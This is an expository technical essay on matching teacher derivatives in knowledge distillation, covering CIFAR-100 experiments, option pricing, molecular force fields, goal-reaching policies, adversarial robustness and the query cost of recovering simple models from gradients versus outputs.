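For ReLU networks, the Laplacian is zero inside each linear piece, so Srinivas and Fleuret state that the error is exactly zero. But Gaussian noise has no maximum length, so some noisy inputs always land on another piece. How often this happens depends on how close the borders between pieces are. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) proves that, at random initial weights, the average distance from an input to the nearest border is at least a constant divided by the number of neurons. In its experiments, the distance stayed roughly the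 same during training. *Effects of Data Geometry in Early Deep Learning* (2023) gives an upper bound of the same form, so larger networks have closer borders. The smaller network in Srinivas and Fleuret's main experiment has about 131,000 ReLU units, if its convolutions preserve the image size.

The missing term returns when noise carries inputs across the borders between linear pieces. Take the three-piece teacher from the first section and the straight line 1.5 + 0.5x that passes through its three sampled values. Their slopes differ by 1.5 everywhere, so the Jacobian term is 2.25σ². At the bend at x = 2, r is 1.5 and the slope of r jumps by −3. At x = 4, r is −1.5 and its slope jumps by 3. The product of r and the jump is −4.5 at each bend, and averaging the total of −9 over the interval of length 6 gives a missing term of −1.5σ². For small noise and inputs spread evenly over the interval,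 the true average effect is therefore 0.75σ², a third of the Jacobian term.

This cancellation happens because adding noise to inputs that already cover a region evenly moves each one slightly but leaves the region evenly covered. The student trains on nearly the same distribution of inputs, each with the teacher's correct output, so its average loss hardly changes. *Kernel Regression and Backpropagation Training With Noise* (Koistinen and Holmström, 1991) makes a related connection between noisy training and kernel density estimation, which spreads each data point into a small cloud.

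How much of the equivalence remains depends on the amount of data. If there are few training inputs, a large enough student can match the teacher's value at all of them. Then r is zero at these inputs, the missing term vanishes (away from bends), and both methods penalise slope errors in the same way. If the inputs are close together and the student is too small to fit them all, adding noise has little effect on ordinary distillation, but Jacobian matching still penalises every slope error in full.

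Even if the values and slopes match at the training inputs, a difference remains at order σ⁴. *Adding noise to the input of a model trained with a regularized objective* (2011) shows that noise also produces a penalty on squared second derivatives at that order. A loss on first derivatives doesn't contain this penalty.

### Choosing a loss for the slopes

Srinivas and Fleuret wanted the derivation to settle which slope error to use. If the student matches outputs with squared error, it should match Jacobians with squared error too. If it matches softmax probabilities with cross-entropy, the same first-order argument gives a different slope term:

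−σ² Σᵢ ∇Tᵢ·∇Sᵢ / Sᵢ

This is hard to train on because dividing by Sᵢ multiplies a class's contribution by a million when its probability is one in a million. The student can also lower the term indefinitely by making its slopes steeper in the teacher's direction. Expanding the logarithm to second order adds ½σ² Σᵢ Tᵢ‖∇Sᵢ‖²/Sᵢ², and the sum of the two terms is smallest when the student's log-probabilities have the same gradients as the teacher's. Some curvature terms are still missing, because the softmax is curved even when the logits are piecewise linear. Srinivas and Fleuret found that squared error on the logits worked much better and was easier to tune, so they used it for distillation.

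The full Jacobian would have required 100 backward passes per image in their main experiment. They instead used only the gradient of the correct class's logit, and suggested using the largest logit when labels aren't used. They reasoned that the largest term could approximate the whole sum, though being sure which term is largest would require computing them all. Unlike Czarnecki and colleagues' random projections, this shortcut doesn't match the full Jacobian on average, because the student isn't trained to match the gradients of the other 99 logits at that image. Part of the gradient may also be irrelevant to classification, because adding the same function to every logit changes each gradient but not the probabilities.

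In some experiments, Srinivas and Fleuret divided each gradient by its length before comparing them. The squared difference between the teacher's and student's gradients is then 2 − 2cos θ, where θ is the angle between them, so a student whose gradient points in the right direction has zero error even if it is ten times too long. They justify this by giving each network its own noise level, inversely proportional to the length of its gradient.

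The main experiment gave the logit error and the Jacobian error the same weight, 1. In the derivation, that corresponds to noise with σ = 1 if the one gradient is treated as the whole sum, or σ = 0.1 if all 100 gradients have equally large errors. In a separate test on the same dataset, noise of 0.1 lowered a normally trained classifier's accuracy from 64.78% to 61.9%, and noise of 0.4 lowered it to 17.69%. Noise with σ = 1 would therefore be far too strong for a small-noise approximation.

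### The CIFAR-100 results

CIFAR-100 is a set of small photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training images per class. Srinivas and Fleuret trained a nine-layer teacher on the full training set, and it reached 64.78% test accuracy. They then trained four-layer students on subsets of the training set, using different combinations of the true labels, the teacher's logits and its gradients. The table gives the students' test accuracy in per cent.

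| Student trained on | 1 image per class | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 | 500 (all) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | 5.69 | 13.90 | 20.03 | 37.60 | 44.92 | 54.28 |
| Labels and logits | 12.13 | 26.97 | 33.92 | 46.47 | 50.92 | 56.65 |
| Labels and Jacobians | 6.78 | 23.94 | 32.03 | 45.71 | 51.47 | 53.44 |
| Labels, logits and Jacobians | 13.78 | 33.39 | 39.55 | 49.49 | 52.43 | 54.57 |
| Logits | 10.73 | 28.56 | 33.60 | 45.73 | 50.15 | 56.59 |
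| Logits and Jacobians | 13.09 | 33.31 | 38.16 | 47.79 | 50.06 | 51.33 |

Adding Jacobians to labels and logits raised accuracy by 6.4 percentage points at five images per class and by 1.5 at 100. On the full set it lowered accuracy by 2.1 points, and by 5.3 when the student had no labels. The table has no error bars, so differences of about a point may be due to chance, but the benefit clearly declines as the number of training images grows.

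Srinivas and Fleuret emphasise that a student trained on labels, logits and Jacobians came close to full accuracy with a fifth of the data. It reached 52.43% with 100 images per class, compared with 54.28% for a student trained on labels alone with all 500. But most of the gain at 100 images per class came from ordinary distillation. Adding logits to labels raised accuracy from 44.92% to 50.92%, and the Jacobians contributed the other 1.51 of the 7.51 points gained. The teacher had also trained on all 500 images per class, so the images withheld from the student still influenced it through the teacher.

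A fairer measure of the Jacobians' benefit is how many more images the student would need without them. If we interpolate between the columns on a logarithmic scale, a student with labels and logits would need about 150 images per class to reach 52.43%. The Jacobians therefore saved about a third of the images at that point, and about half at five and ten images per class. These estimates are rough, and they don't include the extra numbers supplied with each image. For a 32 by 32 pixel colour image, one gradient has 3,072 entries, compared with 100 logits.

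Training on labels and Jacobians without logits did badly with one image per class, even though a gradient has many more entries than the logits. *Local Affine Approximators for Improving Knowledge Transfer* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2018) points out that the gradient does determine the output in a ReLU network without biases, where the output equals the gradient multiplied by the input. This relation doesn't hold with batch normalisation, which rescales and shifts a network's intermediate values, and the networks in these experiments used it.

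That companion report also gives results for CIFAR-10, which has ten classes with 5,000 training images each. Without labels, adding normalised gradients to the logits raised accuracy from 36.73% to 41.43% at five images per class. The gain shrank to 1.85 points at 100 images per class. At 500, adding gradients lowered accuracy by 1.21 points, and on the full set accuracy fell from 88.64% to 85.56%. With labels, adding gradients changed accuracy by no more than half a point at 500 images per class and above.

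Srinivas and Fleuret report the reversal without explaining it. One likely cause is the fixed weight of 1 on the Jacobian term. With 50,000 images, the student can learn much of how the teacher's output changes between inputs from the logits alone, and a four-layer student may not be able to match all the values and slopes at once. Training then makes the values less accurate in order to reduce slope errors that matter less. Since a weight of zero would have given ordinary distillation, the results show that a weight of 1 was too high for the full set, but not whether a small positive weight would have helped.

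The pattern also differs from that in Fisher and colleagues' random-feature model, where gradients helped mainly when the student had few weights for the amount of data. In Srinivas and Fleuret's experiments, the largest gain came when a student with about 0.7 million weights trained on 500 images. Their students could adapt their hidden layers, which a random-feature model can't do, so the two results don't contradict each other. But neither result provides a rule that covers both cases.

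None of these experiments distilled a student on noisy inputs, so they don't test the claimed equivalence directly. In the closest test, Srinivas and Fleuret trained nine-layer classifiers on CIFAR-100 with fixed labels and a penalty on the size of the Jacobian. With the strongest penalty, accuracy on clean images fell from 64.78% to 61.37%, but accuracy under noise of 0.4 rose from 17.69% to 44.96%. Smaller slopes made the classifier less sensitive to noise, as the derivation predicts.

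### Transfer to MIT Scenes, and a loss that would not fall

In the second distillation experiment, the teacher was a 34-layer network trained on ImageNet, and the student was a nine-layer network learning to classify about 6,000 photographs of indoor scenes into 67 classes. Since the teacher's 1,000 classes don't correspond to the student's 67, Srinivas and Fleuret followed an earlier method, Learning without Forgetting, and gave the student two output layers. One learned the scene labels, and the other learned to match the teacher's 1,000 logits on the same photographs.

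To justify noise in this setting, they proved a bound on the student's average mismatch with the teacher on ImageNet. This average is at most the largest mismatch on the scene photographs plus a multiple of the largest distance from any ImageNet image to its nearest scene photograph. Adding noisy copies of the scenes may reduce this distance and cannot increase it. However, the bound is a loose guide because training minimises the average mismatch on the scenes, not the largest one.

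When they added a Jacobian term to this method, the optimiser couldn't reduce that term at all. They suspected vanishing gradients. The error in the Jacobian has to pass back through the student's own gradient computation, and the signal may fade over many layers even when ordinary backpropagation works.

They therefore took derivatives of an intermediate layer. For each position in the image, they summed the squared activations across the layer's channels to get an "attention map", which can be the same size in different architectures. They averaged the map over small windows, picked the largest entry in the teacher's map, and matched the student's normalised input gradient at that entry to the teacher's.

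How well this worked depended strongly on the layer's depth. The results below are for ten training images per class, averaged over two runs.

| Teacher layer and student layer | Reduction in Jacobian loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 7 and 2 | 25.88% | 22.39% |
| 15 and 4 | 15.59% | 21.98% |
| 27 and 6 | 11.55% | 20.45% |
| 33 and 8 | 1.25% | 20.03% |

At the deepest layers, the loss hardly changed, and accuracy was no better than the 20.30% the student reached when trained on labels alone. Even at the shallowest layers, most of the slope error remained. If the student's gradients started nearly at right angles to the teacher's, as random directions in high dimensions usually are, a 26% reduction would leave an average cosine of only about 0.26.

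The best version of the method gave small gains. Adding Jacobians to labels and logits improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.3 points, depending on the number of images. When the student also matched attention maps, the gain was 1.5 points at five images per class and 0.07 on the full set. At 25 images per class, the best student reached 47.31%, while the same network started from ImageNet weights reached 57.65%. Jacobians did not reduce accuracy on the full set, unlike on CIFAR-100, but the two experiments used losses with different forms and weights, so the reason for the difference is unclear.

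In slides presenting the work, Srinivas (2018) concluded only that the noise argument motivates Jacobian matching when data is scarce. No one seems to have published a rerun of the CIFAR-100 comparison with a tuned Jacobian weight and a student trained on noisy inputs. Later researchers have mostly used the idea for other purposes. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* (2026), for example, applies it to control policies. In *Inverse Design for Conditional Distribution Matching*, Meidler, Tolkowsky and Zuk (2026) needed accurate gradients from fast, distilled image generators. Their error bounds treat the student's Jacobian error and output error separately, and they note that existing convergence results don't guarantee that either is small.

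### What perturbed queries reveal

Someone who can see only a model's outputs can still apply the noise argument by sending the model slightly perturbed copies of each input and training the student on the outputs. When data is scarce, this gives the student part of the benefit of Jacobian matching.

Each perturbed query, however, measures the slope in only one direction. The difference T(x + ξ) − T(x) is approximately ξ·∇T, so matching it does not correct errors in the student's gradient at right angles to ξ. Ten perturbed copies of a CIFAR image constrain each logit's gradient in at most ten of 3,072 independent directions and leave the rest free, unless the student can infer them from other images. To recover what a single gradient query returns, the copier would need 3,072 perturbed queries in independent directions, plus the query at the original image.

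One advantage of the perturbed queries is that each returns all 100 logits, so the 3,073 value queries would reveal the full Jacobian, which would take 100 gradient queries, one per logit. Perturbations that are too large cross the borders between linear pieces, and if they are too small, a service that rounds its outputs may return the same answer twice. A service that returns only the top label will usually give the same label for the original and perturbed inputs.

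Random directions may also be poor ones to measure. *Diversity Matters When Learning From Ensembles* (2021) treats distillation on noisy inputs as approximate Jacobian matching but argues that Gaussian noise is ineffective for high-dimensional data. Natural images vary in relatively few directions, so most random perturbations lead away from anything that looks like an image. If images near x varied in only 30 of the 3,072 directions, a random perturbation would have on average about 1% of its squared length in those directions. The paper instead chooses perturbations using a teacher's Jacobian, which requires access to that teacher's gradients.

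The plain Jacobian loss has a similar weakness, because it weights slope errors equally in all 3,072 directions. But a copier who has the gradient can compute the slope in any direction afterwards and give more weight to the directions in which real images differ. With value queries, the copier has to choose the directions before seeing the answers.

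## Derivative matching in control, physics and adversarial robustness

On CIFAR-100, matching derivatives helped less as the number of training images grew, and with the full training set it made performance worse. Option pricing gives a cleaner measure of how much training data derivative matching saves, because a simulator can produce any number of training examples, with or without derivatives.

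### Option pricing

An option is a contract whose payoff depends on future market prices. A call option with a strike of 110, for example, pays however much an asset's price exceeds 110 on a set date, or nothing if the price is lower. In a given model of the market, the option's value is its average payoff over all the paths prices might take. Banks can estimate this average by simulating thousands of paths, but that is slow when they need the value in many market states. A network that predicts the value from the market state is much faster.

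Huge and Savine (2020), in *Differential Machine Learning*, trained option-pricing networks at Danske Bank, with a simulator in place of a teacher network. For each training example, they picked a starting state, simulated a single path and used its payoff as the label. One payoff is a poor estimate of the option's value, but payoffs are right on average, so a network can learn the value from enough of them. They also trained the network to match the derivatives of the payoff with respect to the starting state, computed along the same path. These derivatives average to the slope of the option's value, called its delta, which traders use to decide how much of the asset to hold as a hedge.

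The first test was a call option on a basket of seven assets. A network trained on 1,024 examples with derivatives predicted values better than the same kind of network trained on 65,536 examples without them, and it predicted deltas much better. Derivatives made the examples two to five times slower to simulate and doubled the training time. Even if each example takes five times as long to simulate, using 64 times fewer examples reduces the total simulation time about 13-fold.

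The derivatives also reduced the total amount of data. Each of the 1,024 examples had seven derivatives and one payoff, for a total of 8,192 numbers, an eighth as many as the 65,536 payoffs used without derivatives. This is probably because the derivatives contain less noise. In this market model, an asset's final price is its starting price plus random noise, so the gradient of the payoff is zero if the basket ends below the strike and equals the basket weights if it ends above. A single path can therefore give the exact weights, while a network trained without derivatives has to infer them from many noisy payoffs. The network trained on derivatives learned that only the basket's total price matters, which the other network failed to learn well even from 65,536 examples.

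Huge and Savine also tested a four-asset option with barriers and sudden payouts, and a real book of currency and interest-rate contracts with more than 1,000 inputs. The errors for the book are in millions.

| Quantity | Trained with derivatives | Trained without | Direct simulation, 8,192 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-asset option, value | 0.4 (8,192 examples) | 1.2 (32,768 examples) | 0.2 |
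| Four-asset option, one delta | 2.5 | 32.5 | not given |
| Trading book, value | 1.77 (8,192 examples) | 12.85 (65,536 examples) | 1.70 |

When Huge and Savine trained on eight million examples of the basket option, both networks reached similarly low errors. The advantage of training on derivatives disappeared with enough data, as on CIFAR-100, but it didn't reverse. Raising the weight on the derivative term made little difference. Huge and Savine explain that training on the derivatives alone would lead to the right function, up to an additive constant, so the two terms of the loss don't conflict.

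Derivative labels can be wrong when the payoff jumps. A digital option pays a fixed sum if the price ends above the strike and nothing otherwise. Its payoff is flat on both sides of the jump, so every simulated derivative is zero, even though the option's value depends on the starting price. Huge and Savine replace the jump with a steep ramp, as option traders often do, and use smooth activations instead of ReLUs. *Mathematics of Differential Machine Learning in Derivative Pricing and Hedging* (2024) calls the need for derivative labels that are right on average a prominent hurdle for the method.

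### Forces, energies and Hessians

Chemists simulate molecules with force fields, functions that take the positions of the atoms and return the molecule's potential energy and the force on each atom. The forces are minus the gradient of the energy, so training a force field on both is a form of Sobolev training. A quantum-chemical calculation gives one energy and 3N force components for a molecule of N atoms, so aspirin, which has 21 atoms, has 63 force components for each energy.

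With so many force components, the energies may add little, because the forces determine the energy up to a constant. *On the role of gradients for machine learning of molecular energies* (2020) compares models trained on energies and forces with models trained on forces alone. With 50 training structures of aspirin, the mean energy error was 0.754 kilocalories per mole when training included energies and 1.044 when it didn't. With 1,000 structures, the errors were nearly equal, at 0.144 and 0.151.

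Large force fields trained on many kinds of molecules are accurate but slow. Amin, Raja and Krishnapriyan (2025), in *Towards Fast, Specialized Machine Learning Force Fields*, distilled them into small students that each cover one group of molecules or materials. The student trains on the true energies and forces and also matches the teacher's energy Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the energy with respect to the atoms' positions. The Hessian describes how each force changes when an atom moves, and it determines the molecule's vibration frequencies. For a student that outputs forces directly, matching the Hessian is Jacobian matching, because the Hessian is minus the Jacobian of the forces.

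A molecule of 96 atoms has 288 coordinates, so its Hessian has 82,944 entries. Amin and colleagues compute the teacher's Hessians once and save them. At each training step, the student matches only a few randomly chosen rows, each of which takes one vector-Jacobian product. Using one row per step worked about as well as using more, and each step took 1.6 to 2 times as much computation as a step without Hessians.

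The table gives the mean force error, in thousandths of an electronvolt per ångström, for a student with about a seventh of the teacher's 4.7 million weights.

| Data | Teacher | Student without Hessians | Student with Hessians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 805 structures of amino acids in water | 19.4 | 22.4 | 11.6 |
| 11,171 structures containing iodine | 15.3 | 23.4 | 14.7 |
| 14,331 small building-block molecules | 6.6 | 11.3 | 6.3 |

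The student could outperform the teacher because it also trained on the true forces and covered a much narrower range of molecules. On the amino acids, it ran nearly 12 times as fast. The gains held on larger datasets with a different teacher. On 36,150 materials, matching Hessians reduced the same student's force error from 17.1 to 12.1.

Amin and colleagues tested whether the Hessians themselves were responsible by training students without them, using the teacher's forces instead of the true ones. On the building-block molecules, the force error rose from 11.3 to 14.2. The teacher's forces were a less accurate version of data the student already had for these structures, whereas its Hessians added information about nearby structures. This test doesn't show whether Hessians are better than the teacher's labels for new structures. *Distillation of atomistic foundation models across architectures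 and chemical domains* (Gardner, 2025) uses such labels, transferring knowledge through synthetic data.

Amin and colleagues tuned the weight on the Hessian term, whereas Srinivas and Fleuret had fixed theirs at 1 on CIFAR-100. On the amino acids, the validation error was 22.4 with a weight of zero, 12.3 with 400 and 13.7 with 1,000. Amin and colleagues also halved the weight during training once the student became more accurate than the teacher. This shifted the training towards the true forces when the student had less to learn from the teacher, and it lowered the error from 12.2 to 11.6.

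Adding the Hessian term did not always help. One kind of student predicted forces better but energies worse, probably because the heavily weighted Hessian term outweighed the energy term. Another had a force error of 9.9 instead of 8.4 on one large molecule. The gain was also smaller for very small students, which may be unable to fit all the loss terms at once. Later work on training with curvature includes *Projected Hessian Learning* (2026) and *Hessian-informed machine learning interatomic potential towards bridging theory and experiments* (2026).

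Derivative-informed neural operators apply the same idea to physical simulations. An ordinary neural operator might learn to predict underground water pressure from the permeability of the soil at every point. A derivative-informed one also learns how the pressure would respond to a change in permeability, which engineers need when they infer permeability from measured pressures. The full Jacobian can be enormous, so these methods usually keep only the directions that affect the solution most. The derivatives also take relatively little computation, because they solve a linear equation that can reuse work from the original simulation.

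### Goal-reaching policies

In control, the student can learn from a teacher that has an easier task. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* studies policies that take the current state and a goal and return an action. They learn from recorded behaviour by treating states that the agent later reached as goals. A goal far in the future gives little information about what to do now. For example, a robot can place three cubes in any of six orders and reach the same final arrangement, so the arrangement doesn't show which cube to pick up first.

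Policies trained on distant goals therefore tend to ignore the goal. The paper measures this with two Jacobians, one for how the action changes with the state and one for how it changes with the goal. As the training goals became more distant, the goal's share of the sensitivity fell. Policies trained only to imitate the recorded actions also became much worse at reaching nearby goals, even when a perfect planner gave them a series of easy intermediate goals.

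The remedy starts with a teacher trained only on nearby goals, about ten steps ahead in the cube tasks. The student receives the final goal but learns to match the teacher's actions for an intermediate goal. That much of the method already existed, and the new part is a penalty on the squared difference between the teacher's and student's state Jacobians. The student doesn't match the teacher's goal Jacobian, because the two networks receive different goals.

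This could help simply by making the student less sensitive to irrelevant parts of the state. As a check, the paper also reports results for penalties that shrink all the state slopes, using either their absolute values or their squares. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Task | No Jacobian term | Absolute slopes penalised | Squared slopes penalised | Teacher's slopes matched |
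|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three cubes | 4 | 5 | 4 | 30 |
| Two cubes | 40 | 47 | 37 | 57 |
| Mixed household-style scene | 63 | 69 | 62 | 74 |
| Four-legged robot in a giant maze | 73 | 72 | 74 | 87 |

Smaller slopes helped on some tasks, but matching the teacher's slopes helped much more. The difference was especially clear when a policy trained with three cubes had to move one and leave the others alone. It succeeded in 18% of attempts without a Jacobian term, at most 24% with a uniform penalty and 74% with the teacher's slopes. The student's sensitivity shifted to the cube it was handling at the time. It also became more sensitive to the goal, although it wasn't trained for this directly.

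The teacher was a smaller network than the student, which might have explained the gain. When the teacher had the student's architecture, success on three cubes was still 30%, but success in the giant maze fell from 87% to 80%. The weight on the Jacobian term also mattered. Success on three cubes was 9% with a weight of 0.001, 30% with 0.01 and 23% with 0.1.

The results were less consistent when another network generated the intermediate goals. Jacobian matching raised a humanoid robot's success rate in a large maze from 21% to 47%, but lowered the success rate on the single-cube task from 81% to 59%. The paper suggests that poor intermediate goals may give the student noisy gradients to match. The extra computation increased training time from 0.46 to 0.75 hours on the four-cube task and to 1.75 hours on the largest humanoid maze.

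These experiments used a fixed set of recorded behaviour, so they don't measure how much data Jacobian matching saves. They show that matching the teacher's slopes can help the student even when both learn from the same recordings, because the teacher's easier task produces slopes that the student wouldn't learn on its own.

### Adversarial robustness

An adversarial example is an input with a tiny change, often invisible to people, that makes a classifier give the wrong answer. Adversarial training defends against this by searching for such changes at every training step and training the classifier on the results. The search takes a lot of compute, so *What it Thinks is Important is Important* (Chan, Tay and Ong, 2019) tried to transfer robustness from an adversarially trained teacher through its input gradients, using only ordinary images.

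They first retrained the teacher's last layer for the student's task. They then trained the student to predict the correct labels and to match the gradients of the teacher's cross-entropy loss with respect to the input. The matching loss combined the usual squared difference with a term from a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the student's gradients from the teacher's. The student was trained at the same time to make its gradients harder to distinguish.

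The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy in per cent. The attack may change each pixel by up to 8/255 of the brightness range, and more steps give it more chances to find a harmful change.

| Classifier | No attack | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Student of a handwritten-digit teacher | 93.6 | 63.6 | 56.9 | 43.5 | not given |
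| Student of a Tiny-ImageNet teacher | 88.7 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 45.1 | 43.0 |
| Adversarial training | 87.3 | 55.5 | 47.3 | 45.9 | 45.3 |

The student of the Tiny-ImageNet teacher performed nearly as well as adversarial training, and its accuracy levelled off as the attack grew longer. The digit teacher's student is less convincing, because its accuracy was still falling quickly at 20 attack steps. In another version of the Tiny-ImageNet experiment, accuracy fell from 58.8% at 5 steps to 18.7% at 100, so testing with short attacks can greatly overstate robustness.

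Robustness could transfer without the student copying the teacher's predictions. The teacher, a digit classifier, had only 33.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 after Chan and colleagues fitted a new last layer, and almost no accuracy under a 20-step attack. Its student was far more accurate in both cases. The experiment shows that gradients can transfer a useful property, but it provides little evidence about whether they help a student reproduce a particular teacher.

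On CIFAR-100, with a teacher trained on CIFAR-10, the student's accuracy under a 20-step attack was 3.9% with the squared difference alone, 16.0% with the discriminator alone and 21.7% with both. The student may have benefited more from learning the general character of the teacher's gradients than from matching them pixel by pixel. Training the student took 347 seconds per epoch, compared with 815 for adversarial training, although the robust teacher had to be trained first.

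Later work also sought robustness without a teacher. *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning* cites Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues (2024), who penalise the size of input gradients, and Ganz and colleagues (2023), who study whether gradients that make sense to people imply robustness.

### Why robust teachers have more useful gradients

The input gradients of ordinary image classifiers look like noise, while those of adversarially trained ones loosely resemble the objects in the images. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most ε, the most harmful change moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss. To first order, this increases the loss by ε times the sum of the absolute slopes, ε Σ|∂L/∂xᵢ|. Adversarial training therefore discourages slopes that don't help classification enough to offset this increase, which may explain the difference.

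Ordinary training does little to constrain the slopes of the loss with respect to the input. Suppose that each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR image has a slope of size 0.01. Changing every number by ε = 8/255 in the direction that increases the loss raises it by about 0.96. If the changes have random signs, their effects mostly cancel, and the loss typically changes by about 0.017. A classifier can therefore have many small, meaningless slopes and still perform well on ordinary images with a little random noise.

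Such slopes are hard for a student to learn and of little use to it. Like the ripples in Ackley's function, they may describe the teacher only very close to the training image. Adversarial training makes the teacher behave well throughout a neighbourhood of each image, so its gradient is more likely to remain informative some distance away. It also puts more of the gradient on pixels that matter for classification, a pattern the student can learn across images.

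Chan and colleagues offer a related explanation based on an upper bound on robustness. The bound is higher when the image aligns with the gradient of the gap between the two largest logits. A student whose gradients match the teacher's should therefore have a similar bound. But a high upper bound doesn't guarantee robustness, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this one isn't tight.

### What the successful cases have in common

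Derivatives help most when the target is smooth enough that its slope at one training input helps predict its behavior at neighboring inputs. Huge and Savine therefore smooth discontinuous payoffs. The true function doesn't have to be smooth if the teacher approximates it smoothly. In a puzzle with discrete buttons, matching Jacobians raised the control policy's success rate from 26% to 41%, because the teacher network had replaced the sharp decision boundaries with gradual ones.

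Small changes to the input also need to be meaningful. A small change in an asset's price, an atom's position or a cube's location produces another realistic input, unlike most small changes to the pixels of a photograph. Each derivative therefore measures the effect of a change that could matter in use. A language model's input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and no small change turns one token into another. Its derivatives are usually taken with respect to embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the tokens inside the model, and most points between embeddings don't correspond to any text.

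Another common advantage is having accurate derivatives that take little compute, though they don't always have to come from backpropagation. Amin and colleagues also estimated Hessians from the change in forces after small movements of the atoms, and the final force error changed negligibly.

Finally, labels were scarce or left out something important. In option pricing, derivatives gave a large advantage with thousands of examples and almost none with eight million. Chan and colleagues had all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, but training on ordinary images and their labels didn't make a network robust. The value of gradient matching for a language model therefore depends on how much text the student can train on and whether the teacher's gradients contain useful information that its output probabilities on that text don't.

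## How many output queries one gradient query can replace

The experiments so far measured the benefit of derivatives by training a student and testing it, so their results also depend on the student and the training method. For a few simple kinds of teacher, we can instead calculate how many output queries one gradient query replaces.

### Linear models and logistic regression

A linear model with d inputs computes f(x) = w·x + b. Its gradient is w at every input, so one gradient query reveals all d weights. The output returned with the gradient then gives the bias, b = f(x) − w·x. Without gradients, each query provides one linear equation in d + 1 unknowns, so the copier needs d + 1 queries.

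Logistic regression turns the linear score into a probability with the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). By the chain rule, its gradient is f(x)(1 − f(x))w. Milli and colleagues point out that one gradient and one output therefore determine the weights:

w = ∇f(x) / [f(x)(1 − f(x))]

Suppose a logistic regression model with two inputs returns the probability 0.8 and the gradient (0.32, −0.08). Dividing the gradient by 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 gives the weights, 2 and −0.5. If the input were an image of 784 pixels, one probability and one gradient would be enough to calculate all 784 weights.

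The formula works badly when the model is very confident. If the probability is 0.9999, the same weights produce a gradient of about (0.0002, −0.00005). A service that rounds to four decimal places would return zero for the second entry, and the copier would conclude that the second input has no effect.

### The theorem for one hidden layer

Milli and colleagues proved a similar result for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, which learning theorists call two-layer networks. The network has d inputs, h hidden neurons and a single output:

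f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ max(Aᵢ·x, 0)

Here Aᵢ is the list of d weights leading into neuron i, and wᵢ is its output weight. The neuron is on where Aᵢ·x is positive and off where it is negative. The border between the two regions is a flat surface through the origin, because the network has no biases. The h borders divide the input space into cells, and the same neurons are on throughout each cell.

The gradient at x is the sum of wᵢAᵢ over the neurons that are on, so it is constant inside a cell. At a border, one neuron switches on or off, and the gradient jumps by ±wᵢAᵢ. This jump gives all d of the neuron's incoming weights at once, up to scale and sign.

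For example, take f(x) = 2 max(x₁, 0) − max(x₂, 0), which has two neurons and four cells.

| Cell | Output | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ < 0, x₂ < 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| x₁ < 0, x₂ > 0 | −x₂ | (0, −1) |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ > 0 | 2x₁ − x₂ | (2, −1) |
| x₁ > 0, x₂ < 0 | 2x₁ | (2, 0) |

A straight line from (−3, −1) to (1, 3) crosses x₂ = 0 and then x₁ = 0. Along it, the gradient changes from (0, 0) to (0, −1) and then to (2, −1). The jumps are (0, −1) and (2, 0), which are the weights of the two neurons.

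The proof has two stages. In the first, the algorithm picks a random line through the input space, which crosses every neuron's border exactly once with probability 1. It finds each crossing by binary search, comparing the gradients at the ends and the middle of a segment, keeping a half in which the gradient changes, and repeating until the segment is very short. The difference between the gradients at the segment's two ends is then one neuron's wᵢAᵢ, up to sign.

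The second stage works out on which side of each border the neuron is active. In the example, the jump of (2, 0) would be the same if the first neuron computed 2 max(−x₁, 0), which is active on the opposite side. But at (1, −1) the real network outputs 2, while the alternative would output 0. In general, the algorithm queries the outputs at h points in one cell and at their negatives, then solves the resulting 2h linear equations.

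The theorem requires the vectors Aᵢ to be linearly independent, so that these equations have only one solution. The hidden layer therefore can't have more neurons than the network has inputs. Under this condition, the algorithm recovers a functionally equivalent network with high probability, using on the order of h log h queries. The log h factor comes from the binary searches, which need more steps in a larger network because the borders are closer together along the line.

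This bound doesn't depend on the number of inputs, because a longer input also means a longer gradient. A value query returns one number however long the input is, and the network has dh + h parameters, so a copier using only value queries needs at least on the order of dh of them.

With d = 784 and h = 100, the network has 78,500 parameters, but only 78,400 are independent, because rescaling a neuron's weights can leave the function unchanged. A query that returns the output and gradient supplies 785 numbers, but only 784 are independent, because the gradient determines the output in a network without biases. The copier therefore needs at least 100 gradient queries, compared with 78,400 value queries.

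Milli and colleagues' algorithm needs more than this minimum. If the neurons' weight vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, the paper's probability bounds imply about 43 search steps per neuron for a 90% chance of success. That makes about 4,300 gradient queries, plus 200 value queries for the second stage. Another version of the algorithm estimates each gradient from outputs and would need about 3.4 million value queries here, so each gradient query again replaces about 785 value queries.

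### Why the saving is at most d + 1

As with the perturbed CIFAR images, an outsider can replace a gradient query for a single output with d + 1 value queries, so the factor of d + 1 isn't specific to this algorithm.

If the outputs are precise enough, any method that uses q gradient queries can therefore run on q(d + 1) value queries instead, so gradient access can reduce the number of queries by at most a factor of d + 1. The saving may be much smaller, since the best method for value queries doesn't have to imitate a gradient method.

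The saving also shrinks when the model returns several outputs. If a value query returns k numbers, adding the gradient of one output raises the total to k + d. This is 1 + d/k times as many numbers as the value query returns alone, compared with d + 1 times as many for a model with one output.

| Model | Inputs (d) | Outputs (k) | Ratio, 1 + d/k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit model with one output | 784 | 1 | 785 |
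| Digit classifier | 784 | 10 | 79 |
| CIFAR-100 classifier | 3,072 | 100 | 32 |
| ImageNet classifier | 150,528 | 1,000 | 152 |

Logistic regression with ten classes shows why. The gradient of one class's probability combines the weights of all ten classes, so a single gradient is no longer enough to recover the model. The copier needs nine gradients at the same input and can work out the tenth because the ten probabilities always add up to 1. Without gradients, 785 output queries are still enough, because each returns information about every class. The saving in queries is therefore about 87-fold, slightly more than the 79 in the table because only nine of the ten probabilities are independent.

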